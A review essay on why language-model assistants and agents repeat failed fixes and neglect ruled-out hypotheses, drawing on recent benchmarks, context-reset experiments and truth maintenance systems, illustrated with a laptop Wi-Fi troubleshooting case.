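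*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) tested GPT-4o on a simulated lockbox with four moving parts, some of which block others. GPT-4o often repeated the same sequence of moves, and solved the puzzle in 23 per cent of trials. When each report of what its last move had done had a 40 per cent chance of being false, it solved the puzzle nearly three times as often, and loops became about a quarter less common. The false reports apparently helped because they kept the transcript from leading to the same moves. This explanation is unproven, since false reports could have changed GPT-4o's behaviour in other ways.

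The results may differ because the tasks offer different numbers of alternatives. A lockbox with four parts allows only a few moves, so a new one has a fair chance of being useful. A paragraph can be the wrong length in countless ways, so a new draft is usually wrong too. Troubleshooting a laptop is closer to the lockbox, because the assistant has only a few other causes to consider. If the right cause is among them, stopping the assistant from repeating failed solutions could help more with failure reports than the writing tests suggest.

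### The same idea in new words

*Exact repetition* reproduces the same text or action. *Substantive repetition* tries the same remedy, or tests the same hypothesis, in another form. The reworded password advice from the start of the laptop example is substantive repetition. A program that looks for identical text would miss it because it shares few words with the original.

Models can copy ideas as well as words. Nam and colleagues showed models a correct but unusual solution to a coding problem, such as one rewritten to use recursion, and counted how often the models' own solutions took the same approach. The models tended to repeat it even though other approaches would have worked. The study used only five problems, but the result suggests that blocking a particular string will not stop a model from returning to the idea behind it.

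Some harnesses already detect both kinds of repetition. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes one detector for identical actions taken twice in a row and another for stretches of roughly similar behaviour. Each adds a warning to the transcript. The warning about an identical action quotes the action in full, which Gumaan's results suggest is a mistake, at least with small models. Describing the action instead might work better.

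Repeating an action is not always an error, because the situation may have changed. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) therefore counts an action as a repetition only when the agent takes it in the same state as before, and only from the third time onwards. Even so, repetitions made up 48, 88 and 77 per cent of all steps in the failed tasks on three benchmarks. The agent's model had chosen the right tool in all 200 cases of a separate test that asked for a single choice, so being good at first suggestions evidently did not prevent loops.

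The studies count quite different things:

| Study | What counts as repetition | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gumaan | The same call, token for token or with its arguments reordered | Exact |
| *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* | A whole draft identical to an earlier one | Exact |
| Otani and colleagues | The same tool with the same arguments | Exact |
| *Stop Going in Circles* | The same action in the same state, from the third time on | Exact |
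| Zenkri and Brock | A sequence of at least three moves that occurs twice | Exact |
| *Feedback Friction* | The same final answer, whatever reasoning leads to it | Substantive |
| Nam and colleagues | The same wrong answer, or the same approach to a problem | Both |

Counts of exact repeats are easy to automate and leave little room for argument, but they give only a lower limit on how often a model tries the same thing again, because they exclude a draft with even one word changed. The substantive measures in the table work better for questions with a single answer than for advice, where two suggestions can differ but serve the same purpose.

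For failure reports, judges could label each suggestion with the cause it would fix, such as the password, the driver or the router. A suggestion would count as repetition if a fix for the same cause had already failed, unless the assistant gave a reason to try again. The reworded password advice would then count as repetition, but a suggestion to re-enter the password with its characters visible would not.

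## Losing track of what has been ruled out

Suppose a user reports that re-entering the password failed, and then that reinstalling the driver failed too. If the assistant now suggests a simpler router password, it has gone back to a ruled-out hypothesis. The transcript shows that this happened, but not why.

### Four causes of the same mistake

The first report may be missing from what the model reads because the harness cut it off or a summary left it out. If the report is there, the model may never have concluded from it that the password is now an unlikely cause, or may have concluded this but not used it when choosing the next step. The model may also have no new cause to suggest, and so return to one it has already considered.

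An experimenter could copy the conversation and, in the copy, ask the model whether the password might still be at fault. The answer should help distinguish the causes, which each need a different fix.

| Cause | Likely answer | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The report is missing | "Yes", with no mention of the attempt | Putting the report back |
| The model never drew the conclusion | "Yes", although it can describe the attempt | Writing the conclusion into the transcript |
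| The model drew the conclusion but didn't use it | "Probably not" | Making it choose from the remaining causes |
| The model has no new candidate | "Probably not" | Giving it another possible cause |

A longer context window helps only if the user's report is missing from the context. Remembering the reports does not guarantee a good suggestion, because an agent that follows natural revision returns to the password even with both reports on record.

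### Corrections that stay in view

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which the correction is short, recent and explicit, so the model could hardly have lost track of it. In its opening example, a user wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a software release failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads like a presentation to the board.

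Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were tested on writing, planning and coding tasks that included an ambiguous request and a clarification. Pro succeeded in 42.8 per cent of cases when the ambiguous request came first and 50 per cent when the clarification came first. For Flash, the rates were 45.7 and 55.4 per cent. On coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction 93.5 per cent of the time but changed their work only 86.4 per cent of the time. In at least 7 per cent of coding cases, therefore, a model acknowledged the correction without changing its work.

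In a small further test, an instruction to discard earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer raised success from 17.5 to 27.5 per cent and removed every detectable trace of the old interpretation. The instruction contained no new facts about the task, so where it helped, the models already had the information they needed and had not used it. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results and was also one of the two models tested, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

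A user's report can also remain in the transcript while its meaning is lost. When Lin and colleagues had models summarise the conversation, 62.5 per cent of the summaries presented an open question as settled. Answers based on summaries succeeded more often than answers based on the full history, but also contained more traces of the abandoned interpretation. In the laptop case, a summary that reads "user re-entered the password" would record the event but not its result. In its next reply, the model might then treat the password as dealt with, or as something still to check.

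### Evidence that agents gather and ignore

An agent that runs its own tests doesn't depend on a user's vague reports, but it can still disregard the results. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which now have successors. Some domains mainly required the agent to follow a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others were closer to troubleshooting. In one, the agent had to identify unknown metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for colour changes and solids forming.

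Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the reasoning steps in a sample of the runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments. It then linked the steps that used or contradicted one another. It had to support each label with a quotation from the run. On a sample of 25 runs, the model agreed with human experts 95.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

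Agents ignored a result they had gathered in 68 per cent of runs. In 71 per cent of runs they never updated a belief, and in only 26 per cent they revised one because it had been refuted. They ignored evidence less often in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60 per cent of runs) than in procedural tasks (82 per cent).

These percentages are shares of runs in which a pattern occurred, so a long run with one ignored result counts the same as a run with ten. The 26 per cent is not the share of refutations that led to a revision, because the agent may have met no refutation in some runs.

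Both harnesses in the study added each result to the conversation, so missing evidence is an unlikely explanation. The choice of harness accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the explained variation in success, and Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that work on harnesses alone cannot fix the problem. The comparison doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the two harnesses differed mainly in how the model wrote its actions. We can't infer from it how much a running list of rejected hypotheses would help.

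Labels like these cover only what a model writes, and it may have worked out more than that. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden information, including one where the model had to infer an opponent's strategy from past moves. They trained simple predictors, known as probes, to identify the hidden fact from the model's internal activations, and also asked the model directly. The probe was more accurate than the model's answer in four of five comparisons.

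The same kind of predictor did much worse on several of these facts when given only the raw information in the prompt, so the models had done some of the inference themselves. But they often failed to act on what they had inferred. Playing the best move given the probe's reading would have improved the payoff in about 95 per cent of games. This complicates the test in the table above, because an assistant that answers "yes, it could still be the password" may hold better information internally than its answer suggests.

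### Asking about the same component twice

*JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests troubleshooting conversations directly. Each conversation uses a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks a failure down into possible causes, with a repair at the end of each branch. If a light doesn't turn on, the causes might be an open switch, a failed bulb or a loose plug. The benchmark's trees average 140 entries and cover failures in systems such as power grids and satellites.

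The assistant asks a simulated user about one entry at a time and succeeds only if it finds every fault. A typical case takes about 40 turns. Partway through, the user corrects an earlier observation, and the assistant has to revise its diagnosis.

| Model | Success, all cases | Success, one or two faults | Planning errors, as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 70% | 49% |
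| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 66% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 57% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 34% | 36% |

Planning errors, which include asking again about an entry the user has already reported on, were the most common kind of error for every model except Qwen3-32B, which more often gave the wrong solution. The assistant could see the whole tree and the whole conversation at every turn, so it had both the user's reports and other candidates to try. Wang and colleagues add that the model's written reasoning often showed that it could already tell whether a fault was present, but it didn't move on.

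In one case, the assistant asked whether anyone had made a mistake at an engineer's workstation. The user replied that some steps on the control screen seemed different from usual. The assistant took this as a sign of a mistake there, but asked the user to confirm it. When the user said that an operator had done something unusual, the assistant took this as even stronger evidence of a mistake and again asked for confirmation.

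It was reasonable for the assistant to want a clear answer, but Wang and colleagues had trained the simulated user to give vague descriptions of what it saw, so asking the same question again was bound to produce another one. With a real person, the assistant could have asked about something easier to observe, such as whether anyone had changed a setting that day.

In another case, the assistant made the opposite mistake. It had ruled out a worn impeller and a failed seal in a pump and was checking for a blockage when the user wrote that an earlier judgement about the pump was wrong and that later ones might be wrong too. That made the impeller and the seal possible causes again, but the assistant still treated both as ruled out and repeated its question about the blockage. It had kept its conclusions but lost the link to the observations behind them. A truth maintenance system would have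 recorded that link.

Models solve fewer cases when users make corrections of this kind. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 58.9 per cent of cases when the user never changed an observation, and 41.4 per cent when the user did.

### Deduction games

Games offer a cleaner measure because a program can work out exactly what earlier feedback has ruled out. In Mastermind, a player guesses a hidden code and learns after each guess how close it was. *MastermindEval* (2025) counts a game as perfect if the model's guesses narrow the possibilities to a single code and its next guess is that code. A model that keeps trying other codes has failed to draw the conclusion that the feedback implies. An assistant makes the same mistake if it has ruled out the password and the driver but doesn't name the router, the only remaining cause.

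OpenAI's o3-mini played perfectly in 96 per cent of games on the smallest board and 89 per cent on the largest. For GPT-4o, the figures were 67 and 5 per cent. Small DeepSeek-R1 models, which like o3-mini reasoned before each guess, never exceeded 26 per cent, so reasoning first was not enough by itself. All of these models are old, but the gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o suggests that models can quickly get better at this kind of elimination.

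In *OntoAct* (2026), the software automatically rules out a hypothesis when the repair based on it leaves the fault in place. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an explicit record of competing causes.

The feedback in Mastermind is exact, whereas a failure report often only makes a hypothesis less likely. *WordPolo* (McDonald and Emami, 2026) uses a game with similarly graded feedback. The model has 100 guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, it receives a rank for how close the guess is in meaning, from 1 for the secret word itself to about 318,000. Every prompt contains the full list of guesses and ranks. Repeating a guess uses a turn and earns no score.

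Of 50 puzzles, o4-mini solved 62 per cent, GPT-4.1 42 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 16 per cent. A simple program solved half of them by combining its five best guesses and choosing the nearest word it hadn't tried. Three volunteers solved 48, 72 and 100 per cent.

On the puzzles it failed to solve, Qwen3 with reasoning typically improved for about 20 guesses and then got stuck around rank 6,000. McDonald and Emami also read some of the models' reasoning and found that DeepSeek-R1 often kept to one area of meaning while its guesses got worse, and that models sometimes picked out the parts of the history that justified a failing direction. This resembles the assistant that suggests a simpler router password, because each guess is new but the idea behind it has already done badly. Some of the failures had other causes, such as replies in the wrong format, so the solve rates don't measure this fault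 alone.

### Nothing new to try

A model may return to what it has already tried even when it has a record of its attempts. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested this with a simulated laboratory search over 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters with a hidden quality score. The model can make 60 measurements in 15 rounds and must then name the best candidate it can. Each reading is off by about 7 per cent, so a high one may be due to chance. Only 7 per cent of candidates work at all, and the environment rejects orders for the rest. Before every round, the model is given the complete record of its orders and readings.

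Karim and Keon counted how many measurements each model used on candidates it had already tested. Simple scripted strategies that performed well on the main version of the task used 24 to 38 per cent of their measurements on re-tests. Three of the five models re-tested much more often, and the researchers gave those models three aids. A *ledger* listed every measured candidate with its number of readings and their average. A note explained how the scores depended on the letters and where working candidates tended to cluster. The third aid was a list of ten untried candidates.

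| Model | Share of measurements spent re-testing | Change with ledger | Change with note | Change with list of untried candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | −0.9 | −0.5 | −26.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | +0.8 | +1.5 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | +4.4 | −4.7 | −18.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | – | – | – |

If the models had been re-testing because they lost track of earlier readings, the ledger should have reduced re-testing, since it put all the readings for each candidate on one line. But it never changed re-testing by as much as five percentage points, and for two of the models re-testing rose slightly. The list added no information about what the models had already measured, yet it cut re-testing sharply. A shortage of candidates worth trying therefore looks like a much better explanation here than forgetting.

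Losing track of what has been ruled out isn't the whole explanation, because the three models still used well over half of their measurements on re-tests when they had the list. A program had also ranked the candidates on the list using the model's own readings, so part of the benefit may have come from having that judgement made for the models.

On a version built from real data about a protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash tried an average of only 3.9 different candidates in 60 measurements, and DeepSeek V3.1 tried 2.4. The list improved their final choices by more than three points on a scale with a maximum of about 8.8.

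The comparison with failure reports is limited, because these models went back to candidates that had looked good, while a troubleshooting assistant goes back to one that has failed. But the assistant can also run out of new candidates. Once fixes to the password, driver and router have all failed, it needs another cause, such as flight mode or a limit on the number of devices the router accepts, and reminding it of the three failures won't supply one.

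### When a second test is worth it

Some re-testing is sensible when the evidence is noisy. On the main version of Karim and Keon's task, a simple strategy did best when it used one measurement in four to re-test its leading candidate. The best candidates in that version had such similar scores that one lucky reading could easily put them in the wrong order. On the two versions built from protein data, the top candidates' scores were much further apart, and the same strategy did best with no deliberate re-tests. When Karim and Keon raised the noise to eight times its normal level, re-testing helped on those versions too.

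Even without noise, when a second reading could add nothing, the three models that re-tested most still spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on re-tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little on the main version. In 78 per cent of its runs, it chose a final candidate that it had measured only once. Karim and Keon replayed those runs using the last round to re-test the top candidates, which recovered about a quarter of what the model had lost by choosing badly.

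People also retry things that have just failed, and they may have good reason to. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models an experiment in which 100 children aged seven to ten had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. The right key sometimes failed, and children often tried a key again on the same box straight after it failed.

In the model, a hypothesis that predicts success assigns it a probability of ρ, the child's estimate of the keys' reliability. A failure therefore multiplies the hypothesis's weight by 1 − ρ instead of eliminating the hypothesis. If ρ is 0.8, a fifth of the weight remains, as in the earlier password calculation.

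The model fitted the children's progress best when it allowed both for unreliable keys and for inventing new rules along the way. The evidence for inventing rules is stronger, because allowing for unreliable keys did not clearly improve Qin and colleagues' predictions of each child's next choice.

### Drift over long conversations

Longer conversations give a model more to keep track of, but length alone is not the main difficulty. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models tasks that fit in one message, but revealed them a piece at a time. A user might ask how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and mention only later that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses some to melting. Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent.

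The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, which fit in any context window. Models tended to answer before they had all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on their own earlier wrong answers. Once they had gone wrong, they usually didn't recover. Most of the loss was in reliability. The best attempts at a task were only a little worse, but the gap between the best and worst attempts became much wider.

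Newer models still have this problem. Chen and colleagues adapted tasks from the same benchmark for eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7 per cent when the whole task was in one message and 55.4 per cent when its details arrived over several. Adding two questions that clarified a requirement without changing it lowered accuracy by another 4.4 points.

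Longer conversations tested whether rejected proposals did more damage as they accumulated. Across four models, four rounds of clarification lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while four rounds in which the user proposed a change and then rejected it lowered accuracy by 20.8 points. Both kinds of round added two user messages and left the correct answer unchanged, so most of the larger loss probably came from the rejected content rather than the extra length. Rejected proposals appeared in about 60 per cent of the new errors that followed a single rejection. A long troubleshooting session similarly fills the transcript with causes that have already been ruled out.

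Coding was a partial exception. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored at least 85 per cent in every multi-turn version of the coding tasks, compared with 96 and 98 per cent when everything was in one message. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in conversational and agentic coding may explain this. On database queries and tool calls, the same two models scored between 31 and 49 per cent.

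Not every recent model shared this strength either. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88 to 58 per cent on coding when the user only asked for clarification. The change under discussion in the coding tasks was also always the name of a function. Keeping track of one name is easier than keeping track of which of several diagnoses are still possible, so the two models' results probably overstate how well they would cope with a long debugging session.

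Final answers don't show how a model's beliefs changed during a conversation. Samanta and colleagues measured these changes turn by turn in seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest test, a model saw 100 flips of a coin of unknown bias and gave a probability of heads after each one. If the model initially treats every possible bias as equally likely, the correct probability after *t* flips, *h* of them heads, is (1 + *h*)/(2 + *t*). After three heads in four flips, that is 4/6, or about 67 per cent.

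The smaller models changed their estimates too little, often staying near 50 per cent. Larger models distinguished the coins better but often went too far towards 0 or 100 per cent. The equivalent mistakes in troubleshooting would be to keep suspecting the password after that fix has failed, or to rule it out completely after one careless attempt.

In another test, the models had to infer what type of film viewer a user was from a series of ratings, then predict a rating for a new film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. In simulated medical conversations, models were also worse at judging urgency when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the same evidence. These models are several generations old, so the errors may be larger or smaller in current models.

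The position of a report in the conversation may matter, as well as the number of turns. Sobotka and colleagues found that their models gave too much weight to the first and most recent observations in a game, and that their beliefs moved further from Bayes' theorem as play went on, even though the prompts were short. If conversational assistants have the same bias, they would give the most weight to the user's original description of the laptop and the latest failure, and would be most likely to neglect the report about the password, which came in between.

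## What to carry into the next attempt: fresh starts and explicit records

If a model tends to neglect a report in the middle of a long conversation, the harness can change what the model reads. After a failed attempt, the harness can keep the whole transcript, make a fresh start by sending only the original problem, or replace the transcript with a record of what the attempt showed.

In the laptop case, keeping the full transcript leaves the password instructions where the model can copy them. A fresh start removes the instructions but also loses the failure report. A record could keep the report and leave out the instructions.

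### When repairs stop working

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly repeated repairs lose their value. They gave eighteen models HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. When a program failed, the model received the error and tried again, with six attempts in all. Adnan and Kuhn then fitted a curve to the results:

E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt)

E₀ is the share of problems that the model solves at the first attempt, E(t) is the effectiveness of repair attempt t, and λ is the rate of decay. The curve also gives a time for a fresh start. If θ is the percentage of effectiveness that the model may lose first, the time is

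t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

rounded up to a whole number. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ is 1.11. It loses half its effectiveness after 0.62 attempts and 80 per cent after 1.44, so the fresh start comes after one repair or two. Codestral 22B decays more slowly, with a λ of 0.34, and reaches the same points after three repairs and five.

The table shows the percentage of problems that nine models solved within six attempts.

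| Model | Same conversation throughout | Fresh start at 50% loss | Fresh start at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
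| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

The average gain was 4.0 percentage points with the earlier fresh start and 3.5 with the later one. Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer problem with the earlier fresh start. Since every version had six attempts, extra attempts can't explain the gains.

The decay curve is weaker evidence against long transcripts than this comparison, because the problems that remain after two attempts are mostly the harder ones. Success would fall even if every attempt started fresh. Adnan and Kuhn also tested fresh starts only at the times the formula gave, so the results don't show that it beats a simple rule such as "start again after two repairs". The models are old too, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved every problem within about two attempts, which left no decay to measure.

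### How much harm a failed attempt does

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a mathematical model of the harm. An attempt has T steps, and all of them must succeed. In a clean transcript, each step fails with probability ε₀. Once a failed attempt is in the transcript, each step fails with a higher probability, ε₁. A clean attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and a contaminated one with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. An agent fails K times in a row only if the clean first attempt fails and all K − 1 contaminated ones fail too, so

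P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

Yang applied this to results that the company Verdent published for its coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The agent solved 76.1 per cent of issues on the first attempt and 81.2 per cent within three. The table shows outcomes for 1,000 issues under two assumptions.

| Assumption | Unsolved after one attempt | After two | After three |
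|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt is as good as the first | 239 | 57 | 14 |
| Later attempts succeed 11.3% of the time | 239 | 212 | 188 |

The first row predicts 98.6 per cent success within three attempts, far above the observed 81.2 per cent. Yang chose p₁ = 0.113 to make the second row match the observed rate. With eight steps per attempt, ε₀ is 0.034 and ε₁ is 0.239, so a step is 7.1 times as likely to fail in a contaminated transcript as in a clean one.

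The close match doesn't support the model, because any two success rates of this kind would determine the two unknowns. The ratio also depends on the assumed number of steps: it would be 3.7 with one step and almost 8 with very many.

Differences in difficulty could explain the same figures without any contamination. Suppose Verdent always solves 69.3 per cent of issues, solves another 13.6 per cent half the time, and never solves the remaining 17.1 per cent. It would then solve 76.1 per cent at the first attempt and 81.2 per cent within three, even if every attempt were a fresh start. Yang's own data show that difficulty matters. Two other agents, USEagent and OpenHands, solved 49.5 and 44.1 per cent of tasks within five fresh attempts. They would have solved 86.7 and 79.0 per cent if the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed. Yang attributes these shortfalls to difficulty,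 but doesn't rule out difficulty as the explanation for Verdent's results.

The two explanations lead to different advice. Yang recommends always clearing the context before a retry, which under the model would raise Verdent's success from 81.2 to 98.6 per cent. If difficulty explains the figures, clearing the context would not help. In the example with three groups of issues, a fresh attempt at an issue the agent had just failed would succeed only 14 per cent of the time, because most of the remaining issues would be ones it could never solve.

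### A reset that changed the kind of failure

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) starts from what a new attempt can achieve. If the current attempt has a chance q of succeeding if continued, and a fresh one has a chance p of succeeding with the remaining budget, restarting changes the chance of success by p − q. Even a monitor that is good at spotting doomed attempts can't make restarts useful if p is close to zero.

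In their example, half of all attempts would succeed if left alone. A monitor restarts 90 per cent of the doomed attempts and, by mistake, 10 per cent of those that would have succeeded. If the restarted attempts never succeed, the monitor lowers overall success by 5 percentage points. If they succeed 80 per cent of the time, it raises overall success by 35 points.

Jain and Vedam then replayed recorded runs on issues from SymPy, a mathematics library, to compare a single run of 30 model calls with restarting after 16. For GPT-5.6 Luna, restarting raised success on seven issues from 82.9 to 85.1 per cent, but the gain came entirely from one failed run and disappeared when they added twelve more issues. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, restarting lowered success from 68.6 to 26.3 per cent, because many of that model's solutions came after the sixteenth call. These restarts interrupted unfinished attempts,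 whereas users usually report a failure after an attempt is over.

Another experiment comes closer to clearing a contaminated transcript. Jain and Vedam took four hard issues on which Luna often got stuck sending badly formatted tool calls. In half of the 40 runs, three invalid calls in a row triggered a reset. The harness kept the edited files but replaced the conversation with the original issue and a short summary of which files had changed.

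| Outcome | No reset | Reset |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ended in repeated format errors | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ran out of calls | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average cost | $0.038 | $0.059 |

After the reset, format errors no longer ended runs, but the model used its remaining calls without solving anything. This is at most weak evidence against fresh starts. Any wrong edits survived the reset, and Luna could rarely solve these issues anyway, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. But the result shows that removing a visible symptom from the transcript may not fix the underlying problem.

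A fresh start should therefore help most when the model can often solve the problem from scratch and the failed attempt has left no damage. Short Python functions fit that description. Yang's much larger predicted gain also requires the failed tasks to be about as easy as the rest. The new attempt still has to differ from the old one, but when Gumaan's model always chose the most probable token, deleting the failed step made exact repetition more common.

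Troubleshooting a laptop meets few of these conditions. A new chat does not restore the laptop to its earlier state, and the user has to spend time on every attempt. A failed fix also makes some causes less likely, which a failed draft of a program may not do, and a fresh start discards that evidence.

### Beliefs stored with their reasons

Computer scientists designed programs to keep such evidence long before today's language models. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a system that records the justifications for a program's beliefs, and Doyle gave a fuller account in 1979. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes such a system as an independent module that serves a general problem solver. In a conversational assistant, the language model would be the problem solver and the harness could maintain the record.

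Almeida and Casals explain that Doyle's system labels each belief IN if it currently accepts the belief and OUT if it doesn't. A justification can have an *in-list* of beliefs that must be IN and an *out-list* of beliefs that must be OUT. The system accepts a belief as long as at least one of its justifications meets both conditions.

Suppose the conclusion is "the password is not the cause". Its in-list contains "the password attempt failed", and its out-list contains "the user mistyped". The conclusion is IN as long as there is no reason to think the user mistyped. When the user notices that they typed the letter O instead of a zero, "the user mistyped" becomes IN and the conclusion becomes OUT. Any other belief that depended on the conclusion and has no other justification also becomes OUT. The password is then a possible cause again, without anyone having to remember to reconsider it.

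OUT means only that the system has no accepted reason for a belief. To treat the belief as false, it needs a reason for the opposite. Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* points out that a simple system of this kind has no access to the meaning of its sentences. It can hold a sentence and its negation without detecting the conflict, unless a justification links the pair to a special contradiction node. A harness would likewise be unable to detect that "choose a simpler router password" depends on the password hypothesis unless the model or a person had recorded the connection.

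When the system does find a contradiction, it uses *dependency-directed backtracking*: it follows the justifications back to the assumptions that led to the conflict and withdraws one of them, however old. For example, if a phone also rejects the password on the router's label, the system could withdraw its early assumption that the label was up to date and keep what it had since established about the driver.

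Doyle's system works with one set of assumptions at a time, while the one de Kleer described in *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) handles many at once. Each belief has a *label* listing the smallest sets of assumptions that support it. The system also stores *nogoods*, sets of assumptions that can't all be true. According to Almeida and Casals, the program that de Kleer and Williams used to diagnose circuits ran on this kind of system.

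In the laptop example, let W be "a wrong password is the cause", C be "the user typed the password correctly" and A be "the report of that attempt is accurate". If typing the correct password always fixes a problem caused by a wrong one, {W, C, A} is a nogood, meaning the assistant can hold any two of these assumptions but not all three. "The password is not the cause" gets the label {C, A}.

Suppose the laptop also fails to join a phone's hotspot, and let H be "the hotspot report is accurate". If there is only one fault and a laptop with a working driver always joins, H alone implies that the driver is the cause, so the password is not. The label for "the password is not the cause" becomes {C, A} or {H}. If the user then says to ignore the password attempt, the first set no longer applies, but the second still supports the conclusion. The language models that Park and colleagues tested often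 failed when support was withdrawn in this way.

### A record for the laptop

A conversational assistant doesn't need a full truth maintenance system to benefit from the idea. The harness could maintain a table and include it in each new prompt. After the user has re-entered the password and reinstalled the driver without success, it might look like this:

| Hypothesis | Test | Result | Reliability of the report | What would reopen it |
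|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong password | User re-entered it once, with the characters hidden | Still offline | Moderate: one user in five mistypes, and nobody checked the label | A typing mistake, an out-of-date label, or a sign that reinstalling the driver deleted the saved password |
| Faulty driver | User removed the Wi-Fi adapter and restarted | Still offline | Good: the system installed the driver itself | A failed hotspot test, or a sign that the same faulty version came back |
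| Router is blocking the laptop | None yet | – | – | Still open |
| Something else | None yet | – | – | Still open |

The last two columns preserve information that "password: failed" would lose. On the earlier figures, the password is now slightly more likely than the router to be the cause (0.55 to 0.45). Re-entering the password with the characters visible has a 52 per cent chance of success and takes three minutes, while looking at the router has a 45 per cent chance and takes five. The assistant should therefore suggest re-entering the password next. If the table listed the password only as "failed", the assistant would suggest looking at the router instead.

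The row for "something else" gives the assistant somewhere to go if the checked attempt and the router both fail.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a more elaborate version for research agents. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol stores each hypothesis with a prediction the agent can test, the agent's current probability that the hypothesis is true, its status, and the earlier hypotheses it came from. A log lists every change and can't be overwritten.

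A hypothesis's probability can change only when the agent attaches evidence. For computations and analyses, the agent must also certify that the method was sound and the result valid; otherwise, the system stores the evidence but leaves the probability unchanged. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it can set the hypothesis aside as dormant and give a reason.

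These thresholds would work fairly well for the laptop. After the first failed attempt, the password hypothesis had a probability of 0.23, which was too high for the assistant to mark it as refuted. After a second, checked attempt, the probability was 0.015, which was low enough. But the protocol treats refutation as final, so if the user later found the typing mistake, the assistant would have to enter a refined version of the password hypothesis as a new hypothesis.

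The agent states each probability with a written rationale, without the protocol calculating it, and judges for itself whether the evidence is good enough. In the test runs, every hypothesis that began with a probability above 0.7 was supported in the end. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that these may have been good hypotheses, or that the agent may not have tested them severely enough.

They tried the protocol with GPT-5.5 on questions in materials science, such as which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favours for a family of compounds, and why. On one question, they compared three runs with the protocol to three runs of an agent that made and revised plans. Of the planning agent's steps that they classified, 83 per cent were tests and none were explicit belief updates. With the protocol, the agent made such an update 78 per cent of the time after recording evidence.

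The comparison's design favours the protocol. When the agent with the protocol called its evidence tool and the probability changed, that automatically counted as an update. The planning agent had no such tool, and the researchers had a language model classify its written steps, so it may have revised a belief without writing this in a form that counted. More importantly, Takahara and Mizoguchi didn't compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions. The agent with the protocol tested its final rules by predicting results for compounds it had not yet examined, but there is no matching result for the planning agent.

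Weaker models used the record less well. On the same question, GPT-5.5 entered an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, GPT-5.4-mini 6.7 and GPT-4.1 4.0. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached the results to any hypothesis. A troubleshooting assistant could likewise fail to update the password row after the user had reported on it.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

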